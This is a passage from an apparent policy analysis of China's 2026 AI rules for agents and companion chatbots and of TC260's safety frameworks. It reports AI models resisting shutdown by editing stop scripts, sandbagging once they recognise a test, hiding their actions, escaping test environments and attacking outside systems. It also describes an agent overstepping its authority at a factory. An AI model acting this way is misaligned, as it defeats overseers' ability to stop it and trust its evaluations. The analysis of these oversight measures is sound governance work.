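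Ministries, provinces and cities also have not widely publicised any working platform that measures AI risks specifically, rather than network attacks or online content. One could still exist, since Chinese agencies, especially in state security, often do not disclose their monitoring tools.

Chen's article, reprinted on the financial site JRJ (2026), lists six areas of risk, which suggest what the platform would look for. The first is political security, meaning hostile forces using AI to mass-produce rumours and harmful material. The others are cyberattacks, spying and data leaks, foreign restrictions on technology, the strain on social governance, and warfare. Most of these concern what others might do to China with AI. None covers the risk that a Chinese company's new model turns out to be dangerous, although Chen does criticise open-source agents such as the "lobster" because outsiders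 can take remote control of a user's device.

The item on Chen's list that comes closest to a dangerous capability concerns two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He named them as signs that AI was making it much easier to find software flaws and build malicious programs, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China. Both developers had advertised these abilities, so the ministry could learn of them without any monitoring.

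A platform built around Chen's list could be useful but still miss most of what happens inside Chinese laboratories. Combining the signals that CNCERT, the CAC and the police already collect would speed up warnings between agencies and partly address the Third Research Institute's complaint about poor information sharing. To learn about capabilities, the platform would also need developers' test results and records of serious misuse, which companies would probably hand over regularly only if a law or a condition of registration required it.

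## What do the 2026 rules for AI agents and companion chatbots add?

Before Chen Yixin asked for an AI supervision platform in September 2026, regulators had issued documents on two kinds of product that earlier AI rules did not fit well. In April they issued binding rules, with fines, for companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. Their May policy document on AI agents lists loss of control as a risk but is not binding on companies.

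### The guidelines on AI agents

The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry jointly published the "Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents" (智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见) on 8 May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "guidelines".

The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* shows that 19 of the 38 items describe fields in which China should use agents. These include farm advice, court paperwork, power dispatching and disaster rescue. Ten items deal with safety and governance.

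The Cyberspace Administration of China linked the guidelines to Xi's April 2025 instruction. In its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official quoted his call for monitoring, warning and emergency response, and said that agents' autonomy and wide permissions had already led to privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控).

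The guidelines carry out the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions and, like them, give instructions to officials, not companies. They set no effective date or penalties. The three agencies could not have added fines, because China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal ministry rules to set them. Binding duties come from other rules that already apply to agents. The law firm Reed Smith says these include the AI and algorithm rules and the data and cybersecurity laws.

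### Discover, intervene, block, recover

Item 2 of the guidelines contains the most important requirement for emergencies. Developers must get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism prints beside an English version, is weaker than that. In a passage on software tools, it calls for products such as anomaly detectors to improve the ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from (发现、干预、阻断、恢复) "non-compliant" (非合规) behaviour. The sentence has no subject, so a developer, a university or a ministry could act on it, but none of them has to. The term "non-compliant" may also leave out harmful actions that no rule covers.

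Still, the list is sensible. It amounts to a small emergency system inside the product. The system has to be there because an agent can delete a database in seconds, and the CAC's four-hour reporting deadline starts only after somebody has noticed the problem.

The agencies set no tests. In item 8 they ask for research on testing methods and say that China should "explore" an evaluation system for agent security. An evaluator could check the four abilities like this:

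| Ability | Possible test | What a good result would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Hide runs in which an agent opens forbidden files, or obeys instructions planted in a web page, among thousands of normal runs. Count the catches, the delay and the false alarms. | Misbehaviour that the testers did not think of |
| Intervene | Pause the agent or withdraw a permission halfway through a long task, then count the actions it still takes. | Whether staff would be watching at the right moment |
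| Block | Have testers try to make the agent pay, delete or log in without authority, and see whether any attempt succeeds. | Whether the barrier would hold against a more capable agent |
| Recover | Let the agent delete a copy of a database, then measure how long restoring it takes and what is lost. | Effects on outsiders, such as emails sent or money paid |

Intervening and blocking are much easier to guarantee when the controls are outside the model, because an agent may misread an instruction to stop but can't use a cancelled password. Test environments also need outside controls. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

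The China Software Industry Association published a voluntary standard on security requirements for agents' actions, *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), seven months before the guidelines. Two weeks after the guidelines, the state standards authorities approved eight technical documents on how agents connect with one another. These documents, which are also guidance, appear in Han Kun Law Offices' list of new rules for May 2026. In item 4 of the guidelines, the agencies also propose platforms for registering agents, with each agent's digital identity, declared capabilities and developer details. In an emergency, a victim could use such a register to find out whose agent had entered its system, if the agent was registered.

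### What "operational loss of control" covers

Item 8 lists "loss of operational control" with data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. The agencies don't define the term, but judging by the other risks listed, it most likely means an engineering fault, such as an agent that keeps sending wrong orders to a machine. That is far milder than AI competing with humans for control, which TC260 warned about in 2024.

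The modest wording fits Geopolitechs' report that many Chinese experts think stories of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that, in practice, people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access or shut it down.

This argument is good for an agent that runs on its seller's servers with a spending limit, but much weaker for an agent like OpenClaw, which runs on a private computer. Limits protect people only if somebody sets them, and many OpenClaw users had not. Well-resourced companies do not always manage it either. The Straits Times mentions an intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped in July 2026. In item 34, the three agencies encourage Chinese open-source agent frameworks, which users can run outside the developer's control.

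### The user's final say

Under item 6, users keep the right to know which decisions an agent makes by itself and have the final say over them. The agencies divide decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with permission, and those it may make alone, but they do not assign any specific decisions to these groups. Later rules will have to answer questions raised in Geopolitechs, such as whether an agent may pay a bill, delete files, approve a loan or control industrial equipment.

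The user's final say does little good once the agent has taken an action the user can't undo, such as sending an email. The principle therefore works only if the agent asks before it does anything irreversible, but not so often that the user starts approving requests without reading them.

It also protects only the user. In the case described earlier, an agent deleted a factory's production schedule and then used a saved password to change a supplier's deliveries. The factory would have had the final say, but the supplier, which the agent's decision harmed, would have had none because it is not a user. Item 6 helps a little by requiring agents to stay within what the user has authorised, but a careless factory could have authorised almost anything.

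### No duty to report an agent incident

The guidelines do not require anyone to report incidents. For low-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, item 11 relies on companies' own compliance checks, platform rules, industry self-discipline and "information reporting". The agencies do not specify what information, to whom or by when, so the phrase could mean routine product paperwork.

In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant ministry are to decide where agents may operate and can use registration, testing and product recalls, in line with existing laws and standards. Recall is new to Chinese AI policy and useful, although recalling a downloaded agent would depend largely on users' cooperation.

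Two other items come close to a reporting system. Item 9 proposes to "explore" information sharing and early warning about the agent supply chain, meaning the models, interfaces and add-on tools companies use to build agents. Under item 14, industry bodies would run a voluntary credit rating scheme that marks companies down for, among other things, hiding defects. Hiding a dangerous fault could therefore lose a company its good rating, but would not break a rule.

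An agent incident therefore has to be reported only if it meets the general tests in the CAC's 2025 measures, and the factory case probably did not meet them.

### Binding rules for companion chatbots

The companion rules have more force because they are a formal ministry rule that binds companies directly. The CAC, the NDRC, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services (人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法) on 10 April 2026. The CAC had published a draft on 27 December 2025 and taken comments until 25 January. The measures took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

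The companion chatbot rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public ongoing emotional interaction. The draft, which Huanqiu (2025) printed in full, was broader because it covered emotional interaction of any kind, not only ongoing interaction. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) described the draft as reaching personalised virtual assistants as well as AI companions. The final version excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Most AI agents are work assistants, so these rules do not cover them.

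Covered providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They must remind a user who shows signs of dependence that the content comes from an AI, and show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop at once, so a chatbot may not plead with the user to stay.

### When a user is in crisis

Providers of AI companions have two levels of duty, according to Latham & Watkins. If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming replies and encourage the person to seek help. If the provider detects a threat to life, such as a user saying she has bought pills and intends to take them, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details it collects at sign-up. The second duty also covers major property loss, so it could apply to a user about to send savings to a fraudster.

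The December draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly talked of suicide or self-harm. The final measures appear to have dropped this requirement, since Latham & Watkins describe a duty to "intervene" without specifying that a person must do it. The agencies may have concluded that an app with millions of users could not keep enough trained staff on duty overnight. But if the chatbot has been making the user's despair worse, an automated intervention leaves the same faulty system to handle the emergency.

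No step in this procedure involves notifying a regulator. A single user's death would also not count as a cybersecurity incident if the company's network and data were unharmed. The provincial CAC would most likely learn of the death from the press, a family's complaint or the company's next safety assessment.

### What triggers an assessment

A provider must assess the safety of its service and send the report to the provincial CAC before launching a companion service or adding companion features to an existing service. It must do so again when new technology significantly changes the service, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how well the provider recognises users in extreme situations, how it responds, its training data, usage hours and the correction of major safety problems. Provincial offices review the reports every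 year and can order a new assessment or inspect the premises if a provider has skipped one. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment before they list it.

A provider must also carry out and submit an assessment when its service has security risks that may affect national security or the public interest. Unlike the CAC's incident reporting rules, this duty can apply before anyone has been hurt. So China does have a binding rule requiring developers to tell a regulator about a danger in an AI service that has not yet caused harm, but only if the service is a companion.

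Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk to restrict functions or suspend the service, and to keep records. Latham & Watkins does not mention a report to the authorities under this article, or a deadline in hours. If a serious risk or incident comes to light, officials can summon the company's legal representative, and the company must fix the problem and cooperate with inspectors.

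The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and does actual harm. These upper limits are the highest that a ministry may set on its own authority under a 2021 State Council notice, so the five bodies could not have set them higher. Larger fines would need a statute or a State Council regulation, which is one practical reason a general AI law would matter. For a popular app, an order to stop registering new users would probably hurt more than the fine.

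The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures also leave key concepts and the position of different kinds of provider unclear. They want separate duties for companies that run a companion and companies that only supply the technology. They criticise the use of age alone to identify vulnerable people and would add mental state. The special protections cover only minors and the elderly, so a depressed 35-year-old would not qualify for them.

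### Two different emergencies

| | Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Companion rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Policy document for officials | Binds companies |
| Danger | The system acts without authority, or does damage through tools | The system harms the person talking to it |
| Person protected | Mostly the user, and the public against systemic risks | The individual user, especially minors and the elderly |
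| Emergency measure | Develop tools to discover, intervene, block and recover | Calm the user, intervene, contact a guardian, suspend the service |
| Report to a regulator | No incident duty | Safety assessments, including for some risks before harm |
| Highest fine | None | 200,000 yuan |

The rules for agents and companion chatbots depend less on whether a sentence is politically acceptable than almost any other Chinese AI rules. An agent can do great damage without producing text a censor would object to, and a companion chatbot can isolate a lonely teenager through kind remarks alone. The two documents overlap slightly, because in item 5 of the agent guidelines the agencies warn against agents that use human-like charm to make minors and elderly people dependent.

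### Has regulation moved from speech to actions?

Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment argued to The Guardian that Beijing turned its attention in 2026 from what AI says to what it does, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Chinese lawyers Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar shift in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, writing that regulators have begun to look beyond algorithm performance and content compliance to AI's effects on psychology, behaviour and relationships. Besides the companion rules, they cite new ethics review procedures, a system of standards for humanoid robots and draft rules on digital humans, all from the same few weeks.

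Wang is right that regulators started with attention, but they were already regulating conduct before 2026. The 2022 recommendation algorithm rules banned companies from using algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices and required an option to turn off personalised recommendations (Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). The rules also cover algorithms that dispatch workers and make decisions. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* puts the manipulation of public opinion at the centre of the concerns behind them, which supports Wang's description of where regulators started.

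Content control continues. Article 8 of the companion rules first bans familiar material, from subversion and separatism to rumours and violations of socialist core values, and then bans emotional manipulation. The CAC's clean-up campaign that summer also removed illegal AI content on a large scale. Companion chatbots act almost entirely by talking, so the companion rules still regulate what AI says, but officials now also judge the words by their effect on the listener.

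For agents, which take actions in the full sense, the shift has so far been mostly in policy. TC260 added an appendix on agents to its safety framework in September, but that is also guidance. Wang cautioned that neither the Chinese nor the American government seemed ready for a real loss-of-control incident. Under the 2026 documents, a company can be fined if it keeps refusing to show its users a reminder every two hours, but a company whose agent breaks into a supplier's computer has not breached the agent guidelines, though it may have broken other laws.

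## What do official documents say about dangerous capabilities and loss of control?

The 2026 rules for agents and companion chatbots deal with products that people already use. The fullest official account of what more capable models might do is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024. The first edition described loss of control in one sentence, as a future risk. The third described models that had resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities from testers and broken into outside systems. The framework is voluntary, so it is mainly useful as evidence of what Chinese officials and their advisers worry about and which rules may come next.

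### 2024: one sentence about the future

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 26 risks in two groups, flaws in the technology and dangers in its use. Most were already familiar, such as biased data, leaks and fake news. Loss of control comes last, after discrimination and the disruption of traditional social order, as one of three "ethical risks". TC260 wrote that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans.

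TC260's remedies for ethical risks hardly address the possibility that an AI system might seek power for itself. TC260 advised developers to filter training data, check outputs for discrimination, and equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas with efficient emergency controls. Such controls would help if an AI system running a power station misbehaved, but a system could start seeking power anywhere, including on a developer's research servers.

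TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make and use missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could find and exploit software flaws automatically. TC260 wanted developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets, remove functions that people might abuse, and better trace what customers use a system for.

In this edition, TC260 proposed that China register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold, though it gave no figure. The proposal would have covered models still in the laboratory. The CAC's existing scheme covers only public services, so a company does not have to register a very capable model that it keeps in-house.

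### 2025: a principle and an off switch

The second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out five months after Xi's April 2025 instruction. CNCERT organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 added a governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said the principle was meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival, Jiang reported in China Daily.

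TC260 kept the 2024 sentence about AI competing for control, but added that it could not rule out sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond anything people expected. If that happened, an early warning system that tracked gradual improvement might give very little notice. TC260 also moved the sentence from "ethical risks" to a new group called derivative risks, meaning the effects of AI on society as a whole. The group also includes job losses and data centres' demand for electricity, land and water.

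*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, highlights a new remedy for extreme situations, "circuit breakers and one-click control." A circuit breaker cuts a system off automatically when it crosses a set limit, while one-click control lets a person do so manually. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and calls for control systems at critical stages so that people make the final decision.

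The passage on weapons also became more realistic. TC260 acknowledged that models' broad training datasets may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can also look up documents while answering. Extremists or terrorists could use both to acquire such knowledge. Sheehan and Singer thought this was perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in knowledge with military uses. Yet one proposed remedy was still to exclude sensitive data from training, which does not stop a system from finding the same information in documents later.

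TC260 proposed even less for open-weight models. It warned that they would make it easier for criminals to train malicious models, and proposed more assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it. Sheehan and Singer called this unsatisfying. Officials could learn through assessment that a dangerous model was circulating, but this would not stop copies of it from spreading.

### 2026: things models have already done

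*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published by TC260 on 14 September 2026, still mentions the possibility that AI escapes human control among the derivative risks. The biggest change is that it also places loss of control among the flaws of models themselves, in a new entry called "behaviour deviating from expectations" in the same list as hallucination. The entry says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round security protections. It says a model may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse users' instructions.

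A text box then describes models that changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Other models recognised that they were being tested, deliberately did worse and hid what they had done to get a more favourable result. Some also used flaws in the test environment to break out of it and enter real outside systems, in order to get a better test score.

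TC260 attributes all this to industry reports and doesn't name a model, company or country, so a reader of the box cannot tell whether any of the models were Chinese. The committee had American and Chinese examples to choose from, since both the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had got out of test environments that summer.

The cases show a weakness in the 2025 remedy, since an emergency stop script on the same machine gives little protection if the model can edit it. TC260 similarly concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt a system and to trust its safety tests. A dependable circuit breaker, like the controls on agents, has to be kept where the model cannot alter it.

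The second text box covers cyberattacks that nobody ordered. According to TC260, an agent with a legitimate goal may overstep the rules, decide by itself to attack and then do so, which in serious cases could cause large-scale incidents with no warning. It says that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, broken through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks. The risk is greatest when an agent can run programs and use the network while its isolation and real-time monitoring are weak.

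TC260 has described such behaviour as a present risk, but a developer need not report it under the CAC's 2025 reporting rules if it happens in a laboratory, because the rules would not count it as an incident.

### Self-improving AI and principle 1.5

In the preface to the third edition, TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise themselves through their own learning and undergo "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), meaning that each version helps to build a better one. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this trend will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

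In 2024 TC260 promised timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The corresponding principle in version 3.0 also covers risks to human survival and development. Elsewhere the committee promises to study norms that could be widely agreed on for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

Principle 1.5 is the clearest link to the Politburo session. Under the heading "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", TC260 calls for stronger prevention of prominent risks such as agents going out of control. It also calls for efforts to build systems of "laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk early warning and emergency response" (法律法规、技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系), so that AI "always remains under human control".

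In April 2025 Xi gave no example of the risks these systems should address. TC260 has now linked them to a specific danger, as a CAC official did in May 2026 when explaining the agent guidelines. TC260's wording is also very close to Xi's call at the World AI Conference in July 2026 to keep AI under human control. The preface also repeats a phrase that state media used for his message, about strengthening risk awareness and ensuring that AI is safe and controllable.

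The committee went further than the State Council, which repeated Xi's words under a general heading in its "AI Plus" opinions, but the principle does not assign the work to anyone.

### What "loss of control" means in Chinese

Chinese authors use 失控, "loss of control", for events of very different scale. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no AI-specific definition in Chinese literature. According to the glossary, the word in general use can mean that something stops working according to its rules or to what people want, or that people lose the ability to steer and manage it.

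The 2026 framework covers two kinds of loss of control. In the first, a machine malfunctions but people can still stop it, as when a warehouse robot drives into a shelf and a worker can cut the power. In the second, people cannot readily stop or correct an AI system. In its section on robots, TC260 warns that one machine's loss of control could spread through a fleet of drones, an automated warehouse or a network of vehicles and bring down the whole system. That would be a serious industrial accident, and China's ordinary emergency services would know roughly what to do. A model that disables its shutdown script is a harder case and much closer to what foreign AI safety researchers mean by "loss of control".

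So counting how often 失控 appears in official documents would exaggerate how much they deal with runaway AI. The behaviour they describe is more informative.

### How the risk grades work

In 2024, TC260 suggested grading AI systems. The 2025 edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework added an appendix on grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Assessors consider where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The 2026 edition keeps these three factors in its principles and also has a grading appendix.

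These grades differ from the four severity levels in China's emergency system, which measure an event after it has happened. A risk grade can apply before any incident, and a regulator could require more testing or closer monitoring as it rises, so it is the more promising tool for early warning.

An AI system's grade depends heavily on how an assessor combines the factors. A system that controls a city's water supply would score high for its field of application, and a homework helper with 100 million users would score high for its number of users. An unreleased model that is very good at hacking would score high for intelligence, but it has no users or field of application yet. If the factors counted equally, it might get a lower grade than the water system. To rate it as high risk, officials would have to let a very high intelligence score determine the grade alone.

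Sheehan and Singer describe the 2025 appendix as high-level and a bit bureaucratic, and note that TC260 wanted each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after publishing the 2025 edition, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard. According to SESEC, the standard covers the classification and grading of AI applications, which again suits an AI system used in a hospital better than a model in a laboratory.

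### The appendix on agents

The longest appendix in the 2026 edition is a risk management framework for agents. It takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, three times as many as the one on grading. The main text divides the risks of agents into four kinds:

- **Identity and permissions.** Someone steals an agent's credentials or impersonates it, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands what the user wants, drifts from the task, or pursues a goal that an attacker has planted.
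- **Using tools.** An attacker tampers with a tool or service the agent relies on, or with the data that the tool returns.
- **Memory.** The agent stores things it should have forgotten, or acts on false memories that somebody has inserted.

The factory agent described earlier would fall under the first two. A company can address each of them before an accident by limiting passwords, checking plans and keeping records of what the agent remembers. Most of these risks come from attackers, bad configuration or misunderstanding. Better password management will not solve the separate problem of the model that deceives its testers.

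A change in what models do fairly clearly explains why agents became so prominent in 2026. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told state television that models had moved since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that what an agent does online can now affect the physical world (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

### Monitoring, sharing and emergency measures

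TC260 called for most parts of an emergency system in 2024, seven months before Xi did. It wanted China to track AI vulnerabilities, threats and incidents continuously, and to set up a mechanism for developers and service providers to report and share information about them. It also called for an emergency response mechanism with plans and regular drills, and for a channel for public complaints.

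That edition also included measures for companies and their customers. Developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version, and should write detailed reports of their safety tests. Service providers should monitor risks in real time and promptly report incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities. Organisations in important sectors should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

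Unlike the CAC's later incident rules, the duty to report vulnerabilities does not require damage, but it covers only what providers detect while a system is operating. Developers' test reports have no named recipient, so a bad laboratory result could stay in the developer's files even if everyone followed the advice.

The 2025 edition added shared risk databases, logging during operation and the emergency cut-offs. TC260 also asked for an AI safety assessment system. Geopolitechs compared the first edition to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for the stages from research to use.

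The state broadcaster 央视新闻 summarised the aim of the 2026 edition as enabling companies to discover, locate and deal with problems through internal management and emergency procedures. Government departments are to improve rules and standards and strengthen monitoring and assessment. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested that industry bodies pass on incident reports and notices to customers and security firms. This is sensible because a company may tell its peers about an embarrassing failure sooner than it tells a regulator, but it would leave the regulator dependent on what the industry chose to pass on.

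The edition also has a section on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new technology under supervision with some room for error. Officials mainly present sandboxes as support for innovation, but they could also be used for monitoring, because a regulator would see a product before the public did.

| | 1.0, September 2024 | 2.0, September 2025 | 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
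| Place of loss of control | Last of three ethical risks | A governance principle and a risk to society | A governance principle, a flaw of models, a source of cyberattacks and a risk to society |
| Timing | The future | The future, perhaps suddenly | Some behaviours already observed |
| Emergency measures | Plans, drills, reporting, return to earlier versions | Circuit breakers, one-click control | Companies able to discover, locate and deal with problems |
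| Grading | Proposed for AI systems | Five levels of risk | Risk grading by the same three factors |
| Agents | No separate section | No separate appendix | Own risk section and appendix |

Chinese authorities have since acted on some of these requests. TC260 published its emergency guide for generative AI services in 2025, and the CAC opened a section for complaints about AI applications in June 2026. There is no public sign of the register of highly capable systems, or of a working channel through which Chinese developers share dangerous test results.

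### Guidance that a regulator can use as a yardstick

China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits the third edition of the framework to "the Chinese government", which makes it sound more like an order than it is. The official announcement of the second edition called it a technical document of TC260, and the framework creates no fines or inspections.

Wen said in his television interview that regulators could still measure companies against the framework when carrying out their duties, and that companies would win users' trust by following it. The first effect is probably stronger, because Chinese regulations contain many vague duties, such as taking "necessary measures" to keep a service secure, and an official judging whether a company has done enough needs something to compare it with. An official would find it easier, for example, to call a company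 negligent if it had given an agent unlimited permissions against TC260's published advice.

A longer version of the interview, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), mentions that the 2026 edition prohibits certain conduct when downloading and using open-source models. The interviewer called these prohibitions red lines. Because the document is voluntary, they have force only if they repeat a ban in binding law or a regulator later adopts them.

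TC260 can also turn its own guidance into standards. In January 2025, four months after the framework's first edition, it released a draft overview of the standards needed to carry the framework out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by that October. Sheehan and Singer expect China to move from guidance to standards and rules much faster than the United States. But the part of the framework that moved fastest was about content, which the CAC already regulated.

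### Statements from higher up

TC260 is a fairly technical body, but by late 2026 the party's own press, which is more senior, was using similar language. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warns that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment regarded this as the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong.

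An essay in *Qiushi* is not binding, but its publication shows officials that a subject is acceptable to raise. Before this one appeared, an official who raised the possibility of AI escaping control might have worried about not being taken seriously. However, the essay is about global governance, and a warning to the world is easier to issue than one to Chinese companies.

The State Council's information office published an arms control white paper in November 2025 that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". The newsletter AI Safety in China thought it was the first document directly from the central government to highlight that combination. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention dangers from AI. The newsletter suggests that the government may have singled out chemicals only to draw attention to a workshop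 on them that China had just co-hosted, since other Chinese bodies have discussed AI's biological and nuclear risks.

The same month, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international procedures for catastrophic AI risks, including cross-border early warning, suspending risky experiments and halting model releases. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety, which suggests that in 2025 the subject was still mainly discussed among experts.

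In an essay on AI legislation, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed giving the State Council explicit legal power, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or use of AI systems that threaten human existence. The framework gives no official this power.

### Is concern growing, or is the list just getting longer?

Sheehan and Singer read the 2025 edition as a sign of growing concern over loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The main reason to doubt this reading, which they also give, is that the edition covers nearly thirty risks, while control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. A committee that updates a document every year will naturally add risks to it, and listing many risks commits the drafters to very little.

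The 2026 edition strengthens the Carnegie reading. Its list has grown again, and the new entries on loss of control are prominent. Agents, robots and cyberattacks now open the section on risks in the use of AI, which began with information content in 2024. The first two text boxes are both about models acting against people's wishes, and TC260 now cites evidence of model behaviour that it could previously only speculate about.

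State institutions still disagree about priorities. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, published an AI safety report in November 2025 that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over human-level AI "medium-low" priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely soon. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. By its method, the ranking should rise if the danger becomes more likely, and the cases that TC260 collected ten months later suggest that it is. Those cases are not conclusive, because cheating on a test falls well short of taking control from humanity.

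These passages may also be aimed partly at foreign readers. TC260 publishes the framework in Chinese and English, and the 2026 edition promotes the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China backs, as a platform for global rules. Sheehan and Singer considered this possibility in 2025 and concluded that the framework was mainly for a domestic audience, because it had already led to Chinese standards and TC260 had released it at a domestic event. Both reasons still apply to the third edition.

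The concern is therefore probably real among the people who draft these documents, and it reached the party's theory journal in 2026. But it has no counterpart in binding rules, such as a duty to report that a model has learned to hide its abilities. The framework's drafters work under the CAC, which could create that duty. The grading standard now in preparation would be a natural place to start if it covered models as well as applications.

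## Could the system notice a dangerous capability before it does harm?

TC260's framework now covers models that hide their abilities from testers, but it is voluntary. The one compulsory check before a public AI service can launch is mainly for banned content. Several Chinese institutes test models for biological knowledge and for skill at cyberattacks, deception and self-copying. No rule connects these tests to the compulsory check, so officials would learn of an alarming result only if the tester published it or chose to pass it on.

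### The check before launch

A company must complete a security assessment before filing a public AI service with the CAC (备案). The assessment follows the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025, and Zhang and colleagues describe its two steps. The company first submits documents on the legality of its training data, its rules for labelling data and its plan for monitoring the service. The model must then pass tests for 31 risks.

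Eight of the 31 risks are types of content that violate "core socialist values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are types of discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct such as leaking trade secrets, seven concern individual rights such as privacy and health, and two concern accuracy and reliability. Testers judge all 31 mostly by reading the model's answers.

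TC260 set out the scoring in a February 2024 version of the requirements. The company compiles at least 2,000 test questions covering all the risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that declines to discuss anything sensitive.

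A pass rate works for rules about speech because filters and user complaints will catch many of a chatbot's few bad answers about history, and the company can correct the rest. But someone who wants to make a nerve agent needs only one complete answer. The test also measures whether the model refuses, and a refusal looks the same whether or not the model knows the answer.

In the 2024 version, the drafters told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI and mentioned models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but they included no test for these abilities. Zhang and colleagues cite the passage only as a precedent from an earlier draft, which suggests that TC260 dropped it from the national standard.

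### Models that never face the check

The filing duty covers only public services in China, so it does not apply to models that a company sells only abroad or uses only internally. It therefore also misses the period when a new capability first appears. Developers often use a new model on their own code before they sell it, and during that time an employee could misuse it, a thief could copy it, or the model itself could misbehave.

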